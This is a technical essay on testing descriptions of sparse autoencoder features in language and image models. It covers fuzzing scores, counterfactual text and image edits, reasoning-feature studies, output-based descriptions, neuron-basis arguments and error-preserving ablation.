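A fuzzing score of 0.838 isn't by itself evidence about a description, since a rule that only counts marks can score higher without reading one. To test whether the scorers were counting marks, Chen gave each text that didn't activate the feature the marks of one that did, which reduced the counting rule to chance. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001, so it evidently hadn't relied on the marks' number or position. Showing that it had relied on the description would require repeating the test with shuffled descriptions.

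Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different cue. It accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although such texts might also be harder to judge. For Llama, the difference was only about 4 points.

A cue can inflate scores without changing how features or dictionaries rank. If it adds 0.1 to every score, the order stays the same. The order changes only if the cue raises the scores of some features or dictionaries more than others, by enough to outweigh the real differences between them. Chen looked for such changes in two places.

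The ranking of individual features seemed to follow the descriptions more than the middle-token cue. Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's short examples had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the cleaner passages and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule, although the difference between the two correlations was uncertain. This isn't strong evidence that the cue leaves rankings unchanged. When Chen deliberately added a cue to the cleaner passages, the scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering.

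Chen also examined a published comparison of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, where the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for the larger dictionary and 0.73 for the smaller. The counting rule did slightly worse on the larger dictionary, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed this gap rather than created it. When Llama 3.1 70B rescored the items, removing the cue changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama hadn't reproduced the published order even with the cue present, so its result can't confirm that order.

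Shuffled descriptions are also a weak baseline. For the "wait" feature, a shuffled description might be "Arabic script", which would predict almost nothing correctly. "The word 'wait'", "expressions of hesitation" and "a writer correcting a step" could all do much better, so each could meet Chen's conditions. A stricter control would replace the shuffled description with one of these alternatives and use texts that fit some of the descriptions but not others.

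## Changing the input to separate correlated properties

A test can distinguish two descriptions only on texts where they make different predictions, and ordinary writing may contain very few such texts. Suppose that "wait" and the opening of a correction occur separately in only 1% of the cases where either occurs. A researcher who examines 40 of these cases has a 67% chance ($0.99^{40}$) of finding none where they occur separately. Examining thousands of cases wouldn't help much, because the scores of a perfect description and its rival would still differ by only about 0.01, far less than scores can vary between samples.

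The exceptions also tend to differ from the usual cases in several ways at once. "Please wait in the lobby" contains no correction, but it also has no numbers and comes from a different kind of text. If the "wait" feature doesn't fire on it, any of these differences could be the reason. Hard negatives from a corpus have the same weakness. Researchers can avoid both problems by editing or writing the texts themselves. They can then produce rare combinations as often as they like and keep everything else nearly the same.

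### Four texts for two properties

Two properties can combine in four ways, so a complete test needs at least four texts. Here is a set for the word "wait" and the opening of a correction, with activations for three invented features:

| Text | Word feature | Correction feature | Conjunction feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 17 × 6 is 102." | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word only: "17 × 6 = 102. Wait for the bell." | 2 | 0 | 0 |
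| Correction only: "17 × 6 = 112. No, 17 × 6 is 102." | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither: "17 × 6 = 102. So 17 × 60 is 1,020." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing only two of these texts can mislead. Replacing "Wait" with "No" deactivates both the word feature and the conjunction feature, so the edit doesn't show that the word is enough to activate either. Removing the correction deactivates the correction feature and the conjunction feature. The first three texts are needed to tell the features apart, and the fourth is needed to check that a feature isn't just responding to arithmetic.

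Automated tests often omit one combination of the correlated properties. In the instructions for their agents, Han and colleagues give "She left for Paris" as an example of a negative control, which has the word "for" without a duration. Another of their test sentences, "Batteries last for hours", has both. Testing duration without the word would require a sentence such as "Batteries last all day".

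We can measure a conjunction with what statisticians call the interaction:

$$I = f_{\text{both}} - f_{\text{word}} - f_{\text{correction}} + f_{\text{neither}}$$

The interaction is 0 for the word feature and the correction feature, and 2 for the conjunction feature. But a nonzero interaction can come from either the feature's threshold or the model itself. In the earlier version of the "wait" feature, the word adds 3 to $e_i \cdot x$ and a correction adds 2. With a bias of −4, the activations on the four texts are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the interaction is 1. Before ReLU, the values are 1, −1, −2 and −4, and their interaction is 0. The model represents the two properties separately, and only the feature's threshold turns them into a conjunction. If the interaction were still nonzero before ReLU, the model itself would be adding something for the combination beyond what the two properties add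 separately. "'Wait' opening a correction" correctly describes when the feature fires in both cases, but it describes something the model has computed only in the second.

### Testing supposed reasoning features

Researchers often look for reasoning features by contrast, choosing those that fire more on worked reasoning than on other text. The study behind the sparsity theorem, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, asked whether such features respond to reasoning or to the vocabulary that comes with it. Its definition of a genuine reasoning feature is strict:

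1. The feature fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It doesn't fire on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing its logic.

The researchers ran 22 configurations, which covered six open models, several layers, two collections of reasoning text and three ways of ranking features. In each, they compared reasoning texts with general web texts, all cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. Their main ranking used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text, divided by the pooled standard deviation $s$:

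$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

They usually kept the 100 highest-ranked features as candidates. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so contrast did find features that distinguish the two kinds of text.

To test the second condition, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. A typical insertion put three tokens at the start of a 64-token text. They compared 500 such texts with 500 untouched ones, tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, and kept the most effective. The share of candidates that responded with a $d$ of at least 0.2 was 45–90% in the main configurations and 43–96% across all 22.

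These figures include small effects. If activations followed a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a text with inserted tokens activated the feature more strongly than an unchanged one 56% of the time. At 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect, this would happen 71% of the time. Between 23% and 66% of candidates reached 0.8 in the main configurations, but at most 8% did in the older Gemma 2 models. Keeping the best of eight methods probably added few false positives, because the sampling error in $d$ is only about 0.06 with 500 texts in each group.

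A large $d$ also doesn't guarantee a strong activation. With a bias of −2.5, the "wait" feature fires at 0.5 whenever someone inserts the word into text where the feature was inactive. The effect is perfectly consistent, so $d$ is very large, but the activation is only a fifth of its value on a correction. In one configuration for Gemma 3 12B, inserted tokens raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 they had on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features dominate the mean, so the inserted tokens probably reproduced only part of a typical candidate's response to reasoning text.

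Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, looked for counterexamples for the candidate features that didn't respond to inserted tokens. It read a feature's strongest examples, guessed the pattern, and wrote two kinds of text. The first kind fitted the pattern without involving reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original examples. The second kind paraphrased the original examples, and counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and usually needed only one or two rounds. None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the definition.

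### Whether wording is part of reasoning

These results depend on what counts as reasoning and on when a paraphrase preserves it. One candidate feature fired on a solution to a problem about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives away 4. It also fired on a first-person account of stocking a break room "effectively" and "comprehensively", so it wasn't specific to mathematics or to working anything out. It didn't fire on a paraphrase of the sticker solution, which said that subtracting the stickers given away gives the answer. But the original solution describes someone deciding to subtract, while the paraphrase only states the method, so it is debatable whether the reasoning is the same.

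Another candidate feature fired on first-person instructions for packing china and ironing shirts. The study treats these as non-reasoning text, but many people would call them planning because they set a goal and arrange steps towards it.

The researchers accept that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed. They also say that their tests don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or reasoning that is spread across many features. This matters for the conjunction feature in the table, which doesn't activate when someone inserts "wait" into ordinary text or when someone paraphrases the correction without using the word. It therefore fails the third condition, but any description of it that left out corrections would be wrong. The study gives good evidence that "reasoning" is too broad a description for the features it tested, but much weaker evidence that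 they track words alone.

### Features of whole passages

The model may have the information even though these features fail. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation vector of a passage, or chunk, of 32 to 512 tokens instead of the vector for each token. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average, their Cross-Chunk SAE uses it to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk, and their Joint-Chunk SAE does both.

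Averaging over a chunk of tokens reduces the influence of isolated words. If "wait" adds a vector of length 1 to one token in a chunk of 128, it contributes $1/128 \approx 0.008$ to the average. If the model represents a change of plan with an equally long vector on 40 of the tokens, that contributes 0.31.

To test the result, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning. One kind was backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice because of an obstacle or new information. They used 400 passages of each kind to choose one feature from each dictionary. The model wrote two versions of each remaining passage, one with the reasoning but none of its usual words, and one with the words but no reasoning. Together with the originals and ordinary web text, these versions come close to covering all four combinations of reasoning and words, each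 present or absent.

The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of backtracking passages without the verbal cues, while the features chosen from two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. The model's activations therefore contain information about backtracking that remains when the wording changes. Another feature in the same token-level SAEs might have detected more of these passages.

The test was also harder for the token-level SAEs because the versions without cues left out the words that had activated their features, while the versions with only cues included them. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people searching for reasoning would want to find passages that lack the familiar words. Some of the difference also came from scoring, since a token-level feature counted as detecting a document if it fired strongly enough on any one token. When they averaged one token-level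 SAE's activations over chunks, its detection rate for the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but its rate of correctly rejecting passages with only cues rose by 24 points.

The results across all five kinds of reasoning are less impressive. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free passages detected with the share of cue-only passages rejected. Three versions of the Joint-Chunk SAE scored 59–64%, compared with 47% and 26% for the token-level SAEs. A detector that never fired would score 50%, because it would reject every cue-only passage and miss every cue-free one. The chunk-level features did better than that but were far from reliable. The features of the token-level SAE that scored 26% must have fired on at least 48% of the cue-only passages.

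Wang and colleagues also count planning, which they define as organising actions towards a goal, as a kind of reasoning. By that definition, the instructions for packing china would be a correct detection rather than a counterexample.

### Images that differ in one attribute

Image editing can sometimes change one property of a picture and leave almost everything else in place. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used this to test SAEs for the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one picture lacks an object that the other contains.

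They first used human labels on ordinary photographs to match each attribute with the feature, or small group of features, that best predicted it. Then they checked whether the matched features responded to the edits. A pair counts as 1 if the features begin to fire after the edit, −1 if they stop, and 0 if nothing changes. With $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ as the average for attributes that the edit adds and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ as the average for those it removes, the score is

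$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

For example, if adding spots turns the matched features on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If removing the solid pattern turns its features off in 40% of pairs and never turns them on, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.4. The score is then 0.9 out of a possible 2.

A better match on ordinary photographs didn't always mean a better response to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries have more features that happen to fit the labels, including features for properties that accompany the labelled one. In the scenes, the four top images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball.

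Removing the ball from a tennis scene would test whether this feature depends on the ball. If the feature stopped firing, it could still be about a ball in a tennis scene rather than balls in general. To rule that out, a researcher would also need to test a picture of a ball somewhere else.

### Edits of a single token

Researchers can also search for any small edit that changes the feature, rather than choosing a property to change. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added one token at a time, using an algorithm that looks for the most disruptive choice. They could switch more than 60% of the selected features on or off, and about 90% when trying to switch them off. The model's own activations seemed much less affected. After the edits, the share of cases missed by probes for broad properties,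 such as whether a prompt was harmful or a news headline was about business, rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

Li and colleagues assume that a small change in the tokens is a small change in meaning when they conclude that the features are fragile. But adding "not" to a sentence changes one token and reverses the sentence's meaning. The probes also tested only broad properties, and a feature with narrower content might correctly respond to an edit that doesn't change the topic.

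Ordinary rewording had a milder effect. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, about 30% of the most active features changed, but none of the individually selected features switched on or off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also finds that changes in the set of active features don't match people's judgements of meaning, so counting the changed features is a poor way to measure how much an edit alters the content.

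A successful attack shows that a feature does not always fire when a property is present, which matters to anyone using the feature to warn that the property is present. It is less useful for choosing between descriptions that name correlated properties, because the algorithm selects a token for its effect on the feature, and that token may have no clear relation to any of those properties.

### Edits that change too much

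A hesitation feature would produce the same activations as the conjunction feature on the four texts about 17 × 6, because only the first expresses hesitation. "No" is a confident correction, and "Wait for the bell" is an instruction. A fifth text, "17 × 6 = 102. Hmm, what is 17 × 60?", would separate the two features because it expresses hesitation without the word "wait" or a correction. Each further candidate description may need another text like this. Using several wordings for each cell makes it less likely that an accidental difference explains the result.

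Even a small edit can change two properties at once. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not. In a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", a feature might respond to the second sentence because it is ungrammatical or because its verb ends in "-s". Adding "The cat sleeps" and "The cat sleep" separates these explanations. A feature for verbs ending in "-s" fires on both sentences with "sleeps", while a feature for errors fires on "The cats sleeps" and "The cat sleep".

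Image edits can go wrong too. Klotz and colleagues rejected 36% of the object removals that an automatic check had approved, mostly because the editor hadn't removed the object completely. They estimate that roughly 10% of the bird pairs that passed the automatic check are faulty. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same still switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds.

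Inserted tokens can also make text unnatural, and a feature may respond to that disruption instead of the tokens. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that adding context or a wrapper around a prompt changes the set of active features more than local edits do. In the reasoning-feature study, putting tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of candidates in one configuration, but the comparison texts had no unrelated tokens inserted. Inserting equally odd but irrelevant words would show how much of the effect comes from the disruption.

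Paraphrases need a similar control. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) compares how often a feature stays active on a paraphrase of the original text with how often it is active on a paraphrase of a different text. If these figures were 80% and 30%, only the difference of 50 percentage points would be evidence that the feature responds to the original's content. The researchers also read every paraphrase to check that it preserved the meaning.

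### Properties that no edit can separate

Sometimes one of the four cells has to stay empty. For example, no text can correct a step without reasoning. The other three cells can still test a description of the feature. If the feature also fires on derivations that contain no corrections, "a writer correcting a step" is too narrow, and if it fires only on corrections, "reasoning in general" is too broad.

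Editing the text can't separate properties that differ only in facts outside it. A student's real correction and a textbook author's staged one can have exactly the same words, so the feature has the same activation on both. No edit can then show whether the feature is about "a writer correcting a step" or "a passage that reads like a correction". Choosing between them would require a theory based on more than what activates the feature, such as how the model was trained.

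## What a feature contributes to the model's output

A feature can seem to be about one thing based on the text that activates it and another based on its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but makes words about war more likely. The two topics are connected because people write about trade wars and bidding wars.

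### Promoted tokens

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e \approx 2.7$ relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

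Vocabulary projection applies this last step directly to a feature's decoder direction:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling the model applies to its final vector. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in $w$ and suppresses those with the lowest.

Suppose the "wait" feature has the decoder direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the vocabulary has four tokens. If we leave out the rescaling, the projection is:

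| Token | Unembedding vector | Projection | Change in logit at an activation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "actually" | (1, 2) | 2.2 | +1.1 |
| "," | (2, 0) | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| "the" | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| "so" | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −0.7 |

In an ordinary use of "wait", the feature has an activation of 0.5 and multiplies the odds of "actually" relative to "the" by $e^{1.15} \approx 3.2$. On a correction, the activation is 2.5, so every change in log-odds is five times as large, but the order of the tokens is the same.

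The projection leaves out everything that happens between the feature's layer and the output. Suppose the vectors have a third entry, which is zero for all four tokens, and an early feature has the decoder direction $(0, 0, 1)$. Its projection is zero for every token. But if a later layer copies the third entry into the second, the feature raises the logit of "actually" by 2 for each unit of activation. So a meaningless list of promoted tokens doesn't show that a feature has no effect. The hesitation feature on Neuronpedia that promotes "elman" and "uze" might influence the output through later layers.

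Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on vocabulary projection captured features' effects least well in early layers and gradually better in later ones. The method also works poorly for features that words don't naturally express, such as those that track a token's position.

Another method, TokenChange, is slower but includes the effects of later layers. It runs the model on 32 random passages, holds the feature at a high value and records the average change in each token's logit. Because the passages are random, the measured effect may differ from the feature's effect on texts where it normally fires.

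### Describing features by their effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the tokens from each method and asked it to describe the feature. They compared these descriptions with ordinary ones based on activating texts, using one test for what activates the feature and another for how the feature affects the model's output.

For the input test, another language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the model under study continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers amplified the feature at four strengths. They repeated this with two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

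These are the pass rates for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors:

| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| One description written from all three kinds of evidence | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| All three descriptions joined together | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Evidence about inputs did best on the input test, and evidence about outputs usually did best on the output test. Combining them improved the best result on each test by about 10 percentage points, and evidence about outputs even helped to predict inputs. But for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those based on vocabulary projection.

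Neither test is strict enough to separate correlated descriptions. Both "the word 'wait'" and "'wait' opening a correction" would pass the input test for the "wait" feature, because sentences written from either description would activate it more than neutral sentences. In the output test, the alternatives come from random features, so a judge could match text full of second thoughts to either "hesitation" or "correction".

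Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests. For 41% of these features, the description based on activating texts was similar to the one based on vocabulary projection. For 23%, the two descriptions covered different but compatible aspects, such as business and war. For another 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating texts did, and for the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear connection. So even when both descriptions were successful, one often left out something the other included.

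A feature's effects on the output can also help when no text has been found that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, using the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. They activated 62% of the features from SAEs on activation vectors, but only 9% of those from SAEs on the outputs of neuron blocks. Most of the successful prompts contained just a start-of-text marker and one token. Those features can therefore fire, but such unnatural prompts are weak evidence about what they respond to in ordinary text.

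### Projecting both directions

The encoder direction has a projection too. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare it with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, called embeddings, to find which tokens should activate the feature:

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = W_E\,e_i, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

The rows of $W_E$ are the token embeddings. Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors for the two tasks.

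Liu and Deng looked for features whose projections point to a coherent cluster of tokens. They required the top ten tokens to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the projection to be concentrated on a few tokens. One qualifying feature promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". The spelling rule makes it harder for a cluster of synonyms to qualify.

On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B promoted a coherent cluster. These figures depend heavily on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median values of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Loosening the thresholds to the 25th percentile raised the figure for Gemma 2 9B to 50.5%, and tightening them to the 75th lowered it to 10.0%. A language model's judgments of the token lists mostly matched the classification, but this check covered only features that had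 passed all three criteria or failed all three, which are the easiest to classify.

The pattern across layers changed much less with the thresholds. In Gemma 2, the share of coherent features under both projections is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two projections differ. Almost no early features promote a coherent cluster of tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. Under the encoder projection, many features are coherent in the earliest layers, but almost none are after the first third of the model.

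Liu and Deng conclude that early features in Llama specialise in recognising input tokens and late ones in predicting output tokens. Tied embeddings, as in Gemma, can hide this difference. If an early Gemma feature's encoder and decoder directions both point along the vector for "wait", then "wait" ranks first in both projections. The feature may mainly record that the current word is "wait", although the decoder projection makes it look as if the model expects "wait" next. In models with tied embeddings, lists of tokens promoted by early features therefore need checking against the model's actual output.

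They checked this by setting features' activations to zero. In each of eight layers in two models, they took up to 100 features whose promoted tokens formed a coherent cluster and ran the model on the text that most activated each one. Removing the feature changed the logit of its top promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a feature that fired on the same token but had no coherent cluster changed that logit by only 0.02 to 0.13. The feature with the coherent cluster had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs.

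The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the two decoder directions but not the activations, and they used the text where the first feature was most active. They also measured the logit of a token that only the first feature was supposed to promote. Even so, a logit change of 0.8 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.2, so the projections do identify tokens that these features affect.

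### Features that direct attention

A feature can also affect the output by changing which earlier tokens the model uses. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query and a key for every token, and a token takes most of its information from tokens whose keys match its query. If feature $i$ adds $q_i$ to a token's query and feature $j$ adds $k_j$ to another token's key, this pair contributes to the match in proportion to

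$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query or key.

Liu and Deng calculated these scores for every pair of features in a dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head of the next layer, it would direct more than 95% of its attention to ten other features. About 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Key hubs, which receive strong attention from several other features, made up about 6% of features in Gemma and 1% in Llama. These shares are rough because the calculation divides attention among all the features in a dictionary at once, whereas only a small fraction are active in a real text.

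In at least 93% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed where the head directed its attention more than removing a comparison feature did, as expected. The same was true of key hubs in at least 88% of pairs, although the absolute changes were small. As before, Liu and Deng didn't match the features' activations.

A list of promoted tokens may be the wrong kind of description for such a feature. The "wait" feature might make the model attend back to "17 × 6" so that another part of the model can redo the calculation, even if the feature's own decoder direction doesn't promote any number. "Directs attention to the step in question" would then describe its effect much better than a list of tokens.

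### When the promoted tokens also match

Two features can activate on similar text and promote similar tokens but affect the model's output differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that fire on "green" in text about computer code and promote words for green. Both are active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

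The two features differ in which later features they influence. One connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex code for green, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

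A wider test used ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to do so. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 with only the activating texts. Adding the promoted tokens improved the score only to 0.446, while adding the later features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355. These results show that some features remain indistinguishable even when a researcher looks at both their activating texts and their promoted tokens. But the results are preliminary, and the groups were chosen because their members looked alike, so promoted tokens may still be useful in general.

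### The challenge from neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that looking at outputs also makes ordinary neurons easier to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts: a question about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron helps in both cases because the next word is "John", but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

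Every time a neuron fires, it adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, meaning that it pushes the output in a fixed direction when the context activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This suggests that some neurons seem polysemantic only because researchers have looked for a common theme in their inputs.

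For each neuron in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They then grouped each neuron's firings into modes according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron's firings on two texts about different topics can belong to the same mode if the network processes the texts in the same way.

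Given descriptions of these neurons, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which seldom exposes a description that is too broad. In a stronger result, activations predicted from the descriptions could repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. This shows that the descriptions captured much of the neurons' effect on the model's output, at least for strong activations.

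Goodfire claims more broadly that researchers may not need dictionaries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in another Qwen model have one main job. He acknowledges that the number depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations.

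How sparse a model looks also depends on whether we measure the share of neurons it needs or their number. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need when the same increase in loss is allowed. In Gemma 3, the share needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A complete explanation of one prediction may therefore be very long even if each neuron has a short description.

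These studies suggest that researchers should judge a dictionary feature by its effects as well as by the texts that activate it. A feature activated by unrelated texts might still have a single effect, as the "John" neuron does, so a low score on tests of its inputs doesn't show that it's meaningless. Researchers could also group a feature's firings by how later layers use them. If later layers process the "wait" feature's firings on corrections and on "Please wait in the lobby" the same way, the case for calling it a correction feature is weaker.

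Neurons also have an advantage over SAE features because the model itself adds a neuron's output vector, whereas a decoder direction is only an estimate of something in the model. Korznikov and colleagues showed with partly random decoders that a good description of a feature's inputs doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Testing what the direction does to the output can reveal a poor estimate. Transcoders are closer to neurons in this respect because their features stand in for the output of a block of neurons.

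### One description, a pair or a rule

Many dictionaries still have one short description per feature, even when the explainer sees evidence about both the feature's inputs and its outputs. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method, for example, shows the explainer the text around the strongest activations and the ten most promoted tokens. If such a method described Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature as "war", a reader couldn't tell whether the feature fires on the word, predicts it or does both. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a single description becomes vague when it has to cover several unrelated patterns.

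Describing a feature's inputs and its effect on the output separately, as in "fires on business competition" and "promotes words about war", lets a researcher test each description. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a language model to merge the separate descriptions into a summary, the results were worse than with their other ways of combining the evidence. Joining the descriptions without summarizing them worked best on the output test but was less effective on the input test, possibly because the model that wrote the test sentences failed to identify which parts of the joined description were about inputs.

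A rule of the form "when X, promotes Y" describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, and connects the two. For the business feature, it would be "when a text discusses business competition, promotes 'war'". This is a stronger claim than the pair of labels, because the feature must promote Y when X holds. For the "wait" feature, the rule might be "when 'wait' opens a correction, promotes a restated step". If the feature also fires on the sentence about the lobby, the rule doesn't cover all of its activations.

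Y in the rule can be a token, a later feature or a change in attention, as with "when a step looks wrong, directs attention to it". A feature may need several rules because later layers can use its contribution differently in different contexts. The immediate contribution varies only in size, since the feature's decoder direction is the same every time it fires.

Someone who uses a feature to flag corrections needs to know what activates it, while someone who amplifies it to change the model's behaviour needs to know how it affects the output. Explaining how the model works requires the rule that links the two, which is also the hardest to test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test amplifies features after prompts like "I think", where they may never fire naturally. Passing the test therefore supports a claim about a feature's effect, but doesn't show that the effect follows from what normally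 activates the feature. Liu and Deng come closer to testing the rule because they remove features on text that activates them. To test the rule for "wait", a researcher would remove the feature on many different corrections and check each time whether a restated step became less likely.

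## What changing a feature's activation can establish

Researchers can test a description of a feature by changing the feature's activation, for example by removing the "wait" feature at a correction in the text. Ablation sets the activation to zero where the feature fires, which tests whether the model needs the feature's contribution there. Steering raises or lowers the activation, often on text where the feature is inactive, to test whether this change is enough to alter the output.

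Either test gives evidence about a description only if the description predicts an effect. The description "a writer correcting a step" is about the text. It predicts that ablation will make a restated step less likely only if the model uses information about corrections to predict what comes next. If nothing changes, the description may be wrong, or the model may use the information for something else. If a restated step becomes less likely, that favours the description only over alternatives that predict a different result. "Expressions of hesitation" might predict the same change, because people who hesitate over a step often repeat it.

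### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE rebuilds the activation vector only approximately, leaving an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. Suppose a researcher changes feature $i$'s activation from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ and puts the edited reconstruction in place of the original vector:

$$x_{\text{sub}} = \hat{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i - e$$

This makes the intended change but also removes $e$, so any effect on the output could come from either. Adding the error back leaves only the intended change:

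$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues call this an error-preserving edit. The small dictionary worked out by hand earlier shows the difference. There, $x = (1, 2)$, $\hat{x} = (0.95, 1.95)$ and $e = (0.05, 0.05)$. Suppose later layers compute a score by adding the first entry to ten times the second:

| Edit | Vector | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 21 | 0 |
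| Feature 1 set to zero, error kept | (0.05, 2) | 20.05 | −0.95 |
| Feature 1 set to zero, error dropped | (0, 1.95) | 19.5 | −1.5 |
| No feature changed, error dropped | (0.95, 1.95) | 20.45 | −0.55 |

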